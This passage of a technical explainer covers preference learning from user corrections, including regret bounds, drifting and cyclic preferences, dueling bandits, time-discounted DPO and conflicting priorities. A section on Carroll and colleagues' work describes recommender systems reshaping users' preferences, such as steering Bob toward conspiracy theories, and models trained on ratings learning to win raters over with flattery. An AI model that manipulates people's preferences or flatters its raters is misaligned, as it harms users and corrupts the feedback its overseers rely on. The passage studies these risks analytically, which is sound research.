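They use a random utility model. In each round the person's impression of an item is its true utility plus random noise with a variance of at most V, and the person ranks the items by these impressions. The noise must be log-concave, which includes the normal and logistic distributions. The learner may misorder two items only if their utilities differ by less than ε. Leaving out logarithms, the number of answers needed in the worst case is of order

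- V/ε² for full rankings;
- V/(P_min × ε²) for winners only.

Here P_min is the probability that the least popular item wins. Alovisetti and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds, so no algorithm can remove the factor of 1/P_min.

The four pages from the opening search example show how large this factor can be. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution with scale 1, an item's chance of winning is proportional to e raised to its utility:

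| Page | Utility | Chance of being named best |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 64.4% |
| B | 2 | 23.7% |
| A | 1 | 8.7% |
| C | 0 | 3.2% |

Every full ranking contains a comparison between A and C. If the person names only a winner, the learner learns about these two pages only when one of them wins, which happens in about 12% of rounds. P_min is 0.032, so the requirement for winners is about 31 times that for rankings. Ranking four pages takes more effort than naming the best one, but probably not 31 times as much.

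The factor matters less for regret, because a learner that only has to show the best page doesn't need to know whether A is better than C. Saha and Gopalan (2019) had claimed a rate of order k/ε² for winners that does not depend on P_min. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the difference to an accuracy criterion that allows mistakes among items that rarely win.

With only two items, the winner determines the full ranking, so a pick loses no information about how the person ranks the pair shown. The difficulty for a dueling learner is choosing a pair worth comparing.

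## What happens when the person's preferences change?

The bounds so far assume one fixed set of hidden weights, w⋆, so they count a change of taste as a mistake. To separate changes of taste from mistakes, we let the hidden weights vary by round and write w⋆ₜ for the weights in round t.

There are two common measures of drift. One is the number of abrupt changes, which divide the rounds into stable periods. The other is the path length, the total distance that the weights travel:

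P = Σₜ ‖w⋆ₜ − w⋆ₜ₋₁‖

If the weights move from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0), the path length is 0.89, whether they jump there in one round or move in a straight line over a thousand rounds. If the weights jump four times between vectors of length 1, the path length is at most 8, because two such vectors are at most 2 apart.

When preferences change, the benchmark for regret must also change. Dynamic regret adds up the gap between the proposal and the best option in each round, both valued with that round's weights. Suppose two options have a single feature, +1 for the first and −1 for the second, and the hidden weight is 1 in the first half of the rounds and −1 in the second. Both options have a total utility of zero over the whole run, so a learner that always proposes the first option has no regret against the best fixed option. But in every round of the second half, its proposal is worth 2 less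 than the other option, so its dynamic regret averages 1 per round over the whole run.

### What the unmodified perceptron guarantees

The preference perceptron also has a guarantee when the person's preferences change. The bounds in this subsection and the next are derived from Shivaswamy and Joachims's proof, but they are not theorems from their paper.

The first half of the original proof stays as it is, so the learned weights never grow longer than 2R√T, whatever the person answers. The second half needs a new step. The gain in round t is the product of that round's update with w⋆ₜ, and these products no longer add up to a single product with w⋆. Summation by parts, the discrete version of integration by parts, rearranges them:

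Σₜ gainₜ = Σₜ w⋆ₜ · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ) = w⋆_T · w_{T+1} − Σₜ (w⋆ₜ − w⋆ₜ₋₁) · wₜ

where the last sum starts at round 2. Each of its terms is at most the distance that the hidden weights moved, multiplied by 2R√T. With slack now measured by the current weights, this gives

summed regret ≤ [Σₜ ξₜ + 2R√T (max‖w⋆‖ + P)] / α

If the weights never move, P is zero and the original theorem returns.

With R = 1, hidden weights of length 1, α = 0.5, 10,000 rounds and no slack, the bound on average regret is 0.04 for a person whose preferences never change. With five stable periods, P is at most 8 and the bound rises to 0.36. If the periods are equally long, the bound can be lowered to 0.26, because the learned weights are shorter at the earlier changes.

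The perceptron often adapts much faster than this. Its weights change only when the person corrects it, so their length depends on the number of corrections, not the number of rounds. In the run with options a = (1, 0), b = (0.7, 0.7) and c = (0, 1), the learner settled on b. Suppose the person accepts b for 10,000 rounds and then their hidden weights become (1, 0), which makes a the best option. The learner proposes b once more, and the person returns a. As with the mistaken answers earlier, this single update makes the learner switch to a, so the change causes one correction and a loss of 0.3.

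After many corrections, a change in preferences can cause much larger losses. In the lower-bound construction with 100 unrelated questions, the hidden weights are ±0.1 and the learner ends with weights of ±2. Suppose the person then reverses every preference and has to choose between v and −v, where v is the vector of their old weights. The learner gives v a score of 20 and each correction lowers it by only 2, so the learner proposes v ten times in a row and loses 20 in total. A learner restarted from zero would make at most one mistake, losing 2. With 10,000 questions, the perceptron would make 100 mistakes in a row.

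Protection against noise can cause the same problem. In the earlier example of two pages shown in random order, page A's lead grew by about 100 updates per 1,000 rounds, which protected it from stray clicks. If the person's preference reverses after 1,000 rounds, the lead shrinks at the same rate, so the weights take about another 1,000 rounds to favour page B.

Increasing the perceptron's step size does not help it adapt faster, because this scales old and new corrections by the same factor and leaves the proposals unchanged. The learner has to reduce the influence of old corrections relative to new ones.

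### Restarts and limited weights

The simplest way to forget is to reset the weights to zero. If the learner knows when the preferences change and restarts at those moments, the original theorem applies to each stable period separately. With m periods and hidden weights of length at most W, and without slack,

summed regret ≤ 2RW√(mT) / α

For the five periods in the example, the bound on average regret is 0.089. If the periods are equally long, this corresponds to a bound of 179 on total regret in each period of 2,000 rounds.

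No learner can improve on the restart bound in general. In the 100-question construction, an adversary can redraw all the signs at the start of each period. Each period then has T/m new questions and adds 2√(T/m) to the learner's regret, for a total of 2√(mT). This equals the restart bound when R, W and α are 1.

A learner that doesn't know when the changes happen can restart every H rounds. Applying the perceptron's bound to each block shows that the total gain is at most 2R(WT/√H + P√H). Restarting more often discards more experience but removes outdated weights sooner. The bound is smallest at H = WT/P, which is 1,250 rounds in the example and gives a bound of 0.23 on average regret.

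A smoother method keeps the weights inside a ball of radius W. After each correction, the learner adds the feature difference Δₜ, multiplied by the step size η, to the weights. If the result lies outside the ball, the learner moves the weights to the nearest point in the ball. Shivaswamy and Joachims use a projection like this in their convex preference perceptron, with steps that shrink over time. A constant step size is better for tracking changing preferences.

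Since w⋆ₜ is inside the ball, the projection never moves the learned weights away from it. Hence

‖wₜ₊₁ − w⋆ₜ‖² ≤ ‖wₜ − w⋆ₜ‖² − 2η (w⋆ₜ − wₜ) · Δₜ + 4η²R²

As before, the product (w⋆ₜ − wₜ) · Δₜ is at least the gain. Adding up all rounds and summing by parts again, this time with learned weights no longer than W, gives

Σₜ gainₜ ≤ (W² + 2WP) / (2η) + 2ηR²T

The first term falls with larger steps, which let the learner catch up sooner, and the second rises with them. The best step size is √(W² + 2WP) / (2R√T), which leads to

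summed regret ≤ [Σₜ ξₜ + 2R√(T(W² + 2WP))] / α

For fixed R and W, this is of order √(T(1 + P))/α plus the slack term, so the drift now appears under the square root. In the example, the best step size is about 0.021, which gives a bound of 0.16 on average regret. The step size matters because the ball limits how much old weight new updates must reverse. If the learner instead uses 0.005, the best step size for a person whose preferences never change, the bound is 0.36, the same as the unmodified perceptron's.

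The learner needs R, T and P to choose the step size. It can set the radius W to 1, because it can't observe the scale of the hidden weights and P can be measured in the same units. If T is unknown, the learner can start with a guess and double it whenever it proves too small, which multiplies the regret bound by a constant factor. P is harder to handle, because it depends on weights that the learner never sees.

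One standard solution is to run several copies with different step sizes, as MetaGrad did for errors of unknown size. In the example, nine copies with step sizes that double from 0.005 to 1.28 cover every possible path length. All copies learn from the same corrections, and the learner again averages their weights, favouring the copies that have done best. By the usual guarantee for such averages, this adds at most about 419 to the bound on the total gain, so the bound on average regret becomes 0.25.

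| Learner | What it must know about the drift | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | nothing | 0.36 |
| Nine copies with projection | nothing | 0.25 |
| Perceptron with scheduled restarts | path length | 0.23 |
| Projection with the best step size | path length | 0.16 |
| Perceptron restarted at each change | times of the changes | 0.09 |

### Picks between two options when preferences drift

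Strictly α-informative corrections have an advantage when preferences drift, because the person corrects any proposal that has become inferior. If a dueling learner has settled on one option and compares it with itself, the answers contain no information, so the learner must keep testing other options to notice that the best one has changed.

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) studies duels among K fixed options, where the probability that one option beats another may change. The learner consists of two players, each of which picks one of the two options to show. A player earns a reward when its option wins, so both gradually shift towards options that win often. After each round, each player also gives every option a small extra share of the total weight, about 0.03% for a run of 10,000 rounds, so that an option that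 has been losing for a long time can recover quickly once the person starts to like it.

With S stable periods, the learner's summed dynamic regret is of order √(SKT), apart from logarithms, if it knows S in advance. Without that knowledge, the bound is S√(KT). For ten options, five periods and 10,000 rounds, this is 1,581 instead of 707, leaving out constants. For gradual drift, Saha and Gupta add up the largest change in any of the probabilities from each round to the next. If this total is V, and the learner knows it, the regret is of order

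V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3)

They also prove matching lower bounds, so both rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors.

The simulations show a smaller benefit from designing for drift than the theory might suggest. With ten options and ten stable periods, the learner designed for drift did only slightly better in long runs than two algorithms designed for a fixed benchmark. At each change, the probabilities moved by a random amount with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the changes may have been too small to separate the methods. Under gradual drift, one of the two simpler algorithms again did nearly as well as the learner designed for drift.

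*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) then removed the need to know how often preferences change. If the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option at least half the time, changes S times, the algorithm's regret is near-optimal and grows like √(ST). Changes in the order of the losing options don't count toward S.

Even a change of winner may hardly matter, because the old winner can remain almost as good as the new one. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, therefore count a new shift only once every option has become unsafe since the last shift. An option becomes unsafe when its regret over some stretch of n rounds reaches √(Kn), where K is the number of options. For three options and a stretch of 300 rounds, the threshold is 30, an average regret of 0.1 per round.

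Whether a learner can adapt to such shifts depends on how consistent the preferences are. In Suk and Agarwal's counterexample, a coin toss decides in each round which of two sets of preferences applies. In the first set, option 1 always beats option 3, but it beats option 2 only slightly more than half the time, and option 2 beats option 3 only slightly more than half the time. The second set reverses all these results. Option 2 is safe because it is almost as good as the winner in every round, so no significant shift ever occurs. But every duel looks like a fair coin toss to the learner, so it can't distinguish this situation from one in which option 1 is the safe option. In at least one such situation, its expected regret over T rounds is at least T/8, or 1,250 over 10,000 rounds, while the safe option would lose almost nothing.

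The counterexample requires a person with unusual preferences, for whom two tiny advantages add up to a certain win. Suk and Agarwal show that adaptation is possible if two conditions hold in every round. Call the probability that one option beats another, minus ½, its margin over the other. When i ranks above j and j above k, the margin of i over k must be at least as large as the margins of i over j and of j over k, and no larger than their sum. The logistic model of choice from the previous section satisfies both conditions for any utilities. In the example there, the margin is 0.045 for b over c, 0.050 for c over a, and 0.094 for b over a.

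Under these conditions, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm has dynamic regret of order √(K(L + 1)T) for L significant shifts, and it doesn't need L as an input. It restarts parts of its search at random times and for varying lengths, so it is likely to detect a shift before long. The bound also contains a factor of log³T, so it is informative only for very long runs. With three options, no shifts and a constant of 1, the bound falls below the largest possible regret of ½ per round only after about a billion rounds.

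### Rankings when utilities vary

More feedback per round doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a person ranks several options in every round according to their current utilities. A temperature τ sets how noisy the rankings are. When τ is near zero, the person always ranks the better option first.

Liu and colleagues prove that if utilities can vary freely and τ is at most 0.1, every learner has regret proportional to T in the worst case, even with only two options. A made-up example shows why. In one world, option A is better than B by 1 in a random half of the rounds and worse by 0.1 in the rest. In another world, A is better by 0.1 in a random half of the rounds and worse by 1 in the rest. On average, A is better by 0.45 per round in the first world and worse by 0.45 in the second. But a person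 who makes no errors ranks A first half the time in both worlds, so the learner can't tell which world it is in, and in one of them it loses at least 0.225 per round on average compared with always choosing the better option.

Slowly changing utilities make learning possible. Liu and colleagues estimate the current utilities from the rankings of the last m rounds. They count how often each option ranks above each other option, convert these frequencies into utility differences with the logistic formula, and pass the estimates to any standard online learning algorithm. A long window averages out more noise but contains more outdated rankings. If P is now the total change in the utilities themselves, the estimation errors add up to about

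T/√m + mP

With the best window, this term is of order P^(1/3) T^(2/3), and it adds to the regret of the standard algorithm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for P = 8 and 10,000 rounds, the best window is about 116 rounds and the added regret is about 0.09 per round. If the person ranks only the few options shown in each round, the term becomes P^(1/5) T^(4/5), or about 0.24 per round in the same example.

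The constants depend heavily on how consistent the person is. The error in the estimated utilities contains the factor τ(e^(1/τ) + 1)², which is about 14 at τ = 1 but 49 million at τ = 0.1. As with picks between two options, a person who is almost never wrong reveals little about how much better one option is than another.

These guarantees are also weaker than dynamic regret guarantees, because Liu and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed option. As the opening example showed, a learner can do as well as that option and still make bad proposals for half the run. The result shows how drift makes the learner's information less reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will follow the person's changing taste.

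### Is it drift or noise?

Forgetting earlier feedback worsens the regret bound if the person's preferences haven't changed. In the running example, for a person with stable preferences, a perceptron that restarts every 1,250 rounds has a bound of 0.11 on average regret, compared with 0.04 without restarts. It therefore matters whether people's changing answers reflect new preferences or only noise.

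In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, expected years of life gained and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

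On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer only about 34% of the time over six showings. Answers were less stable when the two patients had more advantages to trade off.

Some of this is surely noise, but probably not all. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The more time had passed between two sessions, the less the two models' predictions agreed. Random errors alone would make the models disagree equally however far apart the sessions were. Some people came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, while others seemed to vary at random.

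For people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, trained models had an error rate 5–16% higher than for stable people, and it rose over time. However, the analysis covers only 404 of the 1,410 participants, and those who kept coming back may be more or less consistent than the rest. Participants also picked between given options, so the study doesn't show how often people would change a correction.

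The theory can't determine which changes in preference are real. If someone returns an unusual option today, the cause could be slack or a change in the hidden weights. The bounds hold under both interpretations, but they bound a different regret in each case. The learner should ignore the answer if it reflects slack and follow it if the weights have changed. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention, but the choices alone may not reveal the cause.

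### Old preference data for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they collect preferences over a long time. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of responses, making it more likely to produce the preferred one, relative to a reference model. DPO normally gives older pairs as much weight as recent ones.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead discount old pairs, which works like a gradual restart. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies a pair's weight by a factor γ below 1 for every time step that has passed. With γ = 0.95, a pair loses half its weight in about 14 steps.

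The method trains a model once on stored data, and the theory covers only its performance under the latest preferences. For a simplified class of models with d features, Son and colleagues prove a bound of order d√B / n^(1/4) on the loss in expected reward, where n is the number of pairs and B is a known upper limit on the path length. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The discount in the theorem, γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), also depends on B. In their artificial test, the true weights have eight entries and a path length of about 3.1 over T = 100 time steps, so the formula gives a γ of about 0.94. In practice, final accuracy was similar for any γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

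Son and colleagues then simulated drift for the language model Llama-2-7b-chat. In one experiment, one automated judge labelled the pairs before a certain step, and a different judge labelled the rest. If the switch comes at step 81 of 100, for example, four fifths of the pairs carry the first judge's labels. When the switch came late and the judges disagreed on more than 70% of the pairs, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and NS-DPO predicted the new ones up to 20 percentage points more accurately. The two methods did about equally well when the judges disagreed on fewer pairs or when there was no drift.

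In another experiment, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored drift. Adding the time step to the prompt did not help much, so the model apparently didn't learn the trend from that alone.

These experiments show that discounting works when the drift is strong and its timing is roughly known. In a third set of tests, which switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the step where the change occurred. For a change at step 81, γ was about 0.76, so even the most recent outdated pairs got about 0.4% of the full weight. A developer with real data would have to estimate when the change occurred. Real drift may also be much weaker than a reversal of most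 preferences. In the kidney study, people departed from their usual answers at most about a fifth of the time.

### Preferences that the system itself changes

So far the hidden weights have followed a path that doesn't depend on the proposals. But a recommender system or an assistant can change what people like or want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, distinguish this influence from the natural evolution of preferences, which is how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. A system influences a person if its actions make their preferences evolve differently.

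The inequalities derived above still hold when the hidden weights react to the learner, because they hold for any sequence of weights. But the meaning of regret changes. Suppose a film service recommends only thrillers until the person wants nothing else. Thrillers are then the best options, and the service incurs almost no further regret. If it had recommended documentaries, the person might have developed a different taste, with different best options. Dynamic regret ignores this possibility because it compares each proposal with the best option under the preferences the person has at the time, which the service helped to shape.

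In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first Bob values this at −100 per round. Once exposed, he values it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to him in either state. Over ten rounds, the totals depend on which Bob does the judging:

| Whose preferences count | Always expose Bob | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before exposure | −1,000 | 0 |
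| Bob after exposure | +1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is in each round | +800 | 0 |

Doing nothing has a regret of 0 by the first standard, 1,000 by the second and 800 by the third. No policy is best under all of Bob's possible preferences, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Someone has to decide which of them count before calculating regret.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide and find problems with all of them. Judging each round by Bob's preferences at the time, as dynamic regret does, rewards the system for exposing him if it plans more than two rounds ahead. Judging every round by his final preferences can reward manipulation even in a single round. They consider standard training on human ratings similar to judging by final preferences, because raters compare a model's responses after reading them and the model may learn to win them over with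 flattery.

Using the initial preferences can lock a person in, even though it sounds safer. If Bob believed in conspiracy theories at the start, the system would keep him believing them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. It can also make people miserable. In another example, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, which scores −10 per round under his new preferences. Son and colleagues note that their method partly resembles this approach, since people will use a model trained on their past preferences.

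A coactive learner proposes the option with the highest current score, so it doesn't plan to change anybody. This removes the incentive to accept a loss now to make the person easier to satisfy later, but the learner's proposals can still influence them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets the most engagement in the current round but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait but could have an incentive to change users' preferences, so neither a short nor a long planning horizon is always safe.

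Another of the eight proposals allows influence only if every version of the person that could arise considers the outcome at least as good as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This would permit a tutor whose help the student values both before and after the lessons. But in Bob's case, only doing nothing passes the test. We can't tell from the table of numbers alone whether that is the right answer, because the numbers would be the same if the system were introducing Bob to music that he disliked at first and later loved.

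## What if no single utility explains the person's choices?

Even with changing preferences, the analysis so far assumes that some weights describe the person in each round. If someone's choices keep cycling, only weights that change at least once per cycle can explain them. The path length is then proportional to T, which makes the drift bounds uninformative.

### A cycle of corrections

Suppose a person always replaces A with B, B with C, and C with A. Each option has its own feature, so the learner can represent any utilities for the three options. The learner breaks ties alphabetically.

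| Round | Weights of A, B, C before | Proposal | Returned | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | A | B | (−1, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | B | C | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | C | A | (0, 0, 0) |

After three rounds the preference perceptron is back where it started, and it goes on proposing each option in turn forever. The gains over one cycle are

[U(B) − U(A)] + [U(C) − U(B)] + [U(A) − U(C)] = 0

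This holds for every utility, so describing the options with more features wouldn't help. Because the gains sum to zero, the slack term in Shivaswamy and Joachims's theorem equals the average regret, as it does for a person who returns every proposal unchanged. The theorem then reduces to

average regret ≤ average regret + 2R‖w⋆‖ / (α√T)

The only utility that fits these answers without slack gives all three options the same value. Regret under that utility is zero, even though the person has rejected every proposal.

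The theorem is more useful if the cycle appears only occasionally. Let A be worth 1, B 0.5 and C 0. In most rounds the person returns A, the best option, but in a random share p of the rounds they follow the cycle. The learner proposes A until a cyclic answer replaces it with B. The next answer usually restores A, but with probability p it leads to C, and from C both kinds of answer lead back to A. For every round in which the learner proposes A, there are therefore p rounds with B and p² with C in the long run, so

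average regret = (0.5p + p²) / (1 + p + p²)

This floor is 0.005 if 1% of the answers are cyclic, 0.054 if 10% are, and 0.5 if all are. At α = 1, the floor equals the mean slack. For p = 10%, the learning term of the bound falls to 0.022 after 10,000 rounds, so most of the remaining bound comes from the cycle. As with the mistaken answers earlier, a learner that also counted acceptances could settle on A.

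### Consistent people, inconsistent group

Majority voting can produce a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even if every member of the group is consistent. Suppose three people share an account and decide each correction by majority vote. Their rankings, from best to worst, are C, B, A; B, A, C; and A, C, B. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so the learner receives corrections that form the cycle above.

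Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a single score per response can reproduce all majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They draw each person's ranking at random from a model in which some responses can be more popular than others. With at least three people, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

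However, the model's popularity weights stay within fixed limits, so a long list contains many responses that are about equally popular. A preference cycle among these responses rules out an exact score but may only slightly reduce the accuracy of an approximate one.

### Other definitions of the best option

Researchers studying dueling bandits have proposed several goals that don't require a utility. To see how they differ, suppose B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time.

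| Goal | In the example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | none | beats every other option more than half the time |
| Borda winner | B | has the highest win rate against a randomly chosen option |
| Copeland winner | a three-way tie | beats the largest number of other options |
| Von Neumann winner | A in 1/6 of rounds, B in 1/6, C in 2/3 | wins at least half the time against every option |

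If choices follow a utility through a link function, the option with the highest utility meets all four definitions. Otherwise, there may be no Condorcet winner, and the Borda winner may lose to another option, as B does to C.

The Borda winner can also change when the catalogue contains duplicates. With five identical copies of C instead of one, A becomes the Borda winner because it beats each copy 60% of the time, even though B still beats A 90% of the time. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) points out that the Copeland winner has the same weakness, and that duplicates are likely when a learner chooses among a huge number of decision rules.

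One proposed solution is the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options. Choosing an option can be treated as a game between two players, each of whom wants their own option to win. The game is symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a mixture that at least ties, on average, with anything the other can play. That mixture is a von Neumann winner, so one always exists, and duplicate options don't affect its guarantee. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner.

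Dudík and colleagues find such a mixture by letting two copies of a bandit algorithm play against each other. They measure regret by how often the best fixed decision rule would have beaten the options shown. If average regret tends to zero, no fixed rule beats the learner's choices in the long run.

The choice of definition matters in practice, at least for Borda winners. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports a test on ranking data in which the von Neumann mixture included a Copeland winner for 99.94% of the preference matrices but a Borda winner for only 77.66%.

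### Can corrections serve these goals?

If the person reliably replaces any option that another one beats, a learner can find a Condorcet winner among K options with at most K − 1 corrections by discarding each option the person replaces. The perceptron, however, might never find the winner. For example, the original cycle could also include an option W that beats A, B and C, while the person still replaces A with B, B with C and C with A. The perceptron would never propose W, because W's weight stays at zero and at least one other option's weight is always zero or higher.

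The Borda winner depends on how the person searches. If they compare the proposal with one randomly chosen alternative, an option's acceptance rate is its Borda score. In the example, the person would accept A 35% of the time, B 65% and C 50%. If they look first at options they expect to like, acceptance rates no longer measure Borda scores.

With one feature per option, the perceptron's proposals don't approach the von Neumann winner even when the person searches at random. An option's weight is the number of times the person returned it minus the number of times the learner proposed it, counting an acceptance as both. Since the weights grow at most like √T, the learner ends up proposing each option about as often as the person returns it. In the example, it proposes A in 20% of rounds, B in 45% and C in 35%. B beats that mixture 54% of the time, so the perceptron narrowly misses the guarantee.

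Another learner could estimate all the win rates from these random searches and calculate the right mixture. But if the person chooses what to look at, their answers may not contain enough information. Suppose we add an option D to the original cycle, and the person always replaces D with A. D might lose to all three other options, and then the von Neumann winner mixes A, B and C equally. But D might also beat B and C, and the person never reveals this because they return other improvements on B and C. The von Neumann winner then mixes A, B and D equally, and D beats the first mixture two times out of three. To distinguish these cases, the learner would have to ask for direct comparisons between D and the other options.

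### When the learner lacks the right features

Some contradictions disappear when the learner has more information about the options. Suppose it describes day trips by two features, museum and park. In winter it proposes a park and the person returns a museum, which changes the weights from (0, 0) to (1, −1). In summer it proposes a museum and the person returns a park, so the weights go back to (0, 0). The person is consistent, but with only these two features the learner can't represent a preference that depends on the season.

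Teso, Dragone and Passerini (2017), in *Coactive Critiquing*, let the learner ask for the missing feature. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Propose the option with the highest score under the current features, and receive an improvement.
2. Check whether any weights would rank the returned option above the proposal in every round so far.
3. If no such weights exist, ask why the latest returned option is better.
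4. Turn the answer into a new feature with a weight of zero.
5. Make the usual perceptron update, including the new feature if there is one.

In the example, the winter and summer corrections contradict each other, so the learner asks in summer why the park is better. The person replies that they like being outdoors in summer. The learner adds a feature that is 1 for a park in summer and 0 otherwise, and the update changes the weights to (0, 0, 1). The learner now proposes a park in summer, and after a few more corrections it gets both seasons right.

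The regret bound contains one additional term. Let ζₜ be the part of the gain in round t that comes from features the learner doesn't yet have. The product of the learned and hidden weights now grows by the gain minus ζₜ, because the update includes only the features the learner has. The rest of the perceptron's proof still works. In particular, because a new feature starts with a weight of zero, the proposal keeps the highest score after the feature is added. The result is

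average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) Σₜ (ξₜ + ζₜ) + 2R‖w⋆‖ / (α√T)

Suppose the person's weights are 1 for museums, 0 for parks and 2 for parks in summer. The summer correction then has a gain of 1, but it would have a loss of 1 if only the museum and park features counted, so ζₜ is 2 without the new feature and 0 with it. If the seasons alternate and the learner never asks, it can get every proposal wrong, with an average regret of 1. The missing features then add exactly 1 to the bound.

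Teso and colleagues tested coactive critiquing on simulated people who made the smallest change that improved the proposal, with some noise. When asked for a reason, they usually named a feature that contributed a lot to the improvement. In an artificial task with 50 features, ordinary coactive learning with access to all of them reached zero median regret after 11 rounds. Coactive critiquing started with two features and took 41 rounds to do the same, by which time it had about 30 features. Ordinary learners restricted to 80% of the features or fewer never reached zero median regret.

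A second task was to plan trips among ten cities in the Italian province of Trentino, with 25 basic features and 92 that the learner could acquire. From round 50, the method did about as well as an ordinary learner with 60% of the features, although it had acquired only about 20. This comparison somewhat favours critiquing, because the ordinary learners were given random features, whereas the simulated people tended to name important ones.

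A single mistake can also create a contradiction that no new feature resolves, and the learner may then ask for a reason in every round. Teso and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say it didn't occur in their tests. A genuine cycle among A, B and C would cause the same problem, because no features of the options can explain the answers.

### Conflicting priorities in one person

Someone can also have several priorities that don't combine into a value for each separate decision. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with m priorities. Each priority j assigns a utility uⱼ to a whole decision rule F, which specifies what to do in every case, and has a weight ωⱼ. The weights add up to one, and the total utility is

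U(F) = Σⱼ ωⱼ uⱼ(F)

Flanigan and Si use this total to calculate regret, without claiming that the person most prefers the rule that maximises it.

In one of their examples, a rule allocates two equally valuable goods between recipients a and b. The person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1, and a is their relative. The best rule gives one good to each recipient and has a utility of 0.95. When the person is asked only who should get the first good, equality favours whoever doesn't get the second. That could be either recipient, so these considerations cancel and the person chooses a because of family. The same happens with the second good, so a standard learner gives both to a. This rule has a utility of 0.1, so its regret is 0.85.

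Neither more data nor a better learning algorithm would help. Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority is perfectly balanced in this way in every comparison, adding it only makes the answers look more or less noisy. Priorities that don't cancel exactly can distort the answers or even produce cycles. If the person wants a to receive 60% of the goods and b 40%, and weighs both possibilities for the other good equally, they favour a in each separate question, so the learner again gives everything to a.

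Improvement feedback can reveal these priorities if each proposal covers all the related decisions. If the learner proposes giving both goods to a, the person can return an allocation that splits them, for a gain of 0.85. To learn from this correction, the learner still needs a feature that represents equality. If it proposes one decision at a time, corrections lose the same information that pairwise choices do.

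Priorities can conflict even when each decision can be judged separately. Flanigan and Si add up the evidence for each of two options instead of looking only at the difference between them. The person is indifferent if both totals are low, and in conflict if both are high and similar, as when choosing between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers.

In simulations, a learner that assumed logistic choices had to choose among five candidates with five features. When the simulated people were indecisive, some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some chose the candidate most like themselves. The average loss was only 0.5% of the available utility with coin tossing, 1.1% with the most important priority, and 2.6% with the most similar candidate. The losses from the worst decision were far larger, at 21%, 17% and 39% of the largest available range, in the same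 order.

Letting simulated people say they couldn't decide made learning much faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, average regret after 25 questions was 0.03% of the available utility, compared with 1.2% when they always had to choose but did so exactly as the learner assumed. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately apart from some noise, but real people might say they can't decide just to avoid a difficult question.

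A coactive learner usually gets no answer showing that a person is conflicted. If a conflicted person leaves the proposal unchanged, the perceptron doesn't update. This avoids a wrong update, but the algorithm can't distinguish conflict from approval.

### Improvements for one person that harm others

When many people use the same system, a correction may help the person who makes it but make the result worse for everyone else. Suppose 60% of the people who search for "jaguar" want the car, 40% want the animal, and the system can show two pages. The first relevant page is worth 1 to a user, and a second adds 0.2. Showing one page of each kind gives every user 1. Showing two car pages gives an average of 0.72, and showing two animal pages gives an average of 0.48.

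If users may replace the whole list, each would replace the mixed one. A car user gains 0.2 from a second car page, but average utility falls by 0.28. An animal user also gains 0.2, but average utility falls by 0.52. The expected gain in average utility is therefore −0.376, even though every user returned a list that is better by their own standard. The best list has a slack of 0.376 when measured by average utility.

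Raman and Joachims (2013) address this problem for sets and rankings in *Learning Socially Optimal Information Systems from Egoistic Users*. Their two algorithms aim to maximise the average utility of all users, using feedback such as clicks from users who each act on their own utility. Raman and Joachims prove upper bounds on social regret for a class of submodular utilities, where each additional similar item adds less value, as in the jaguar example. Their experiments on diversifying search results also support the approach. Self-interested feedback can therefore produce good results for a group, but the learner has to be designed for it.

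### Is a utility still a useful approximation?

If only 1% of the answers follow a cycle, the regret floor of 0.005 in the example is little reason to stop using a utility. A utility over features also lets the learner apply what it has learned to new queries.

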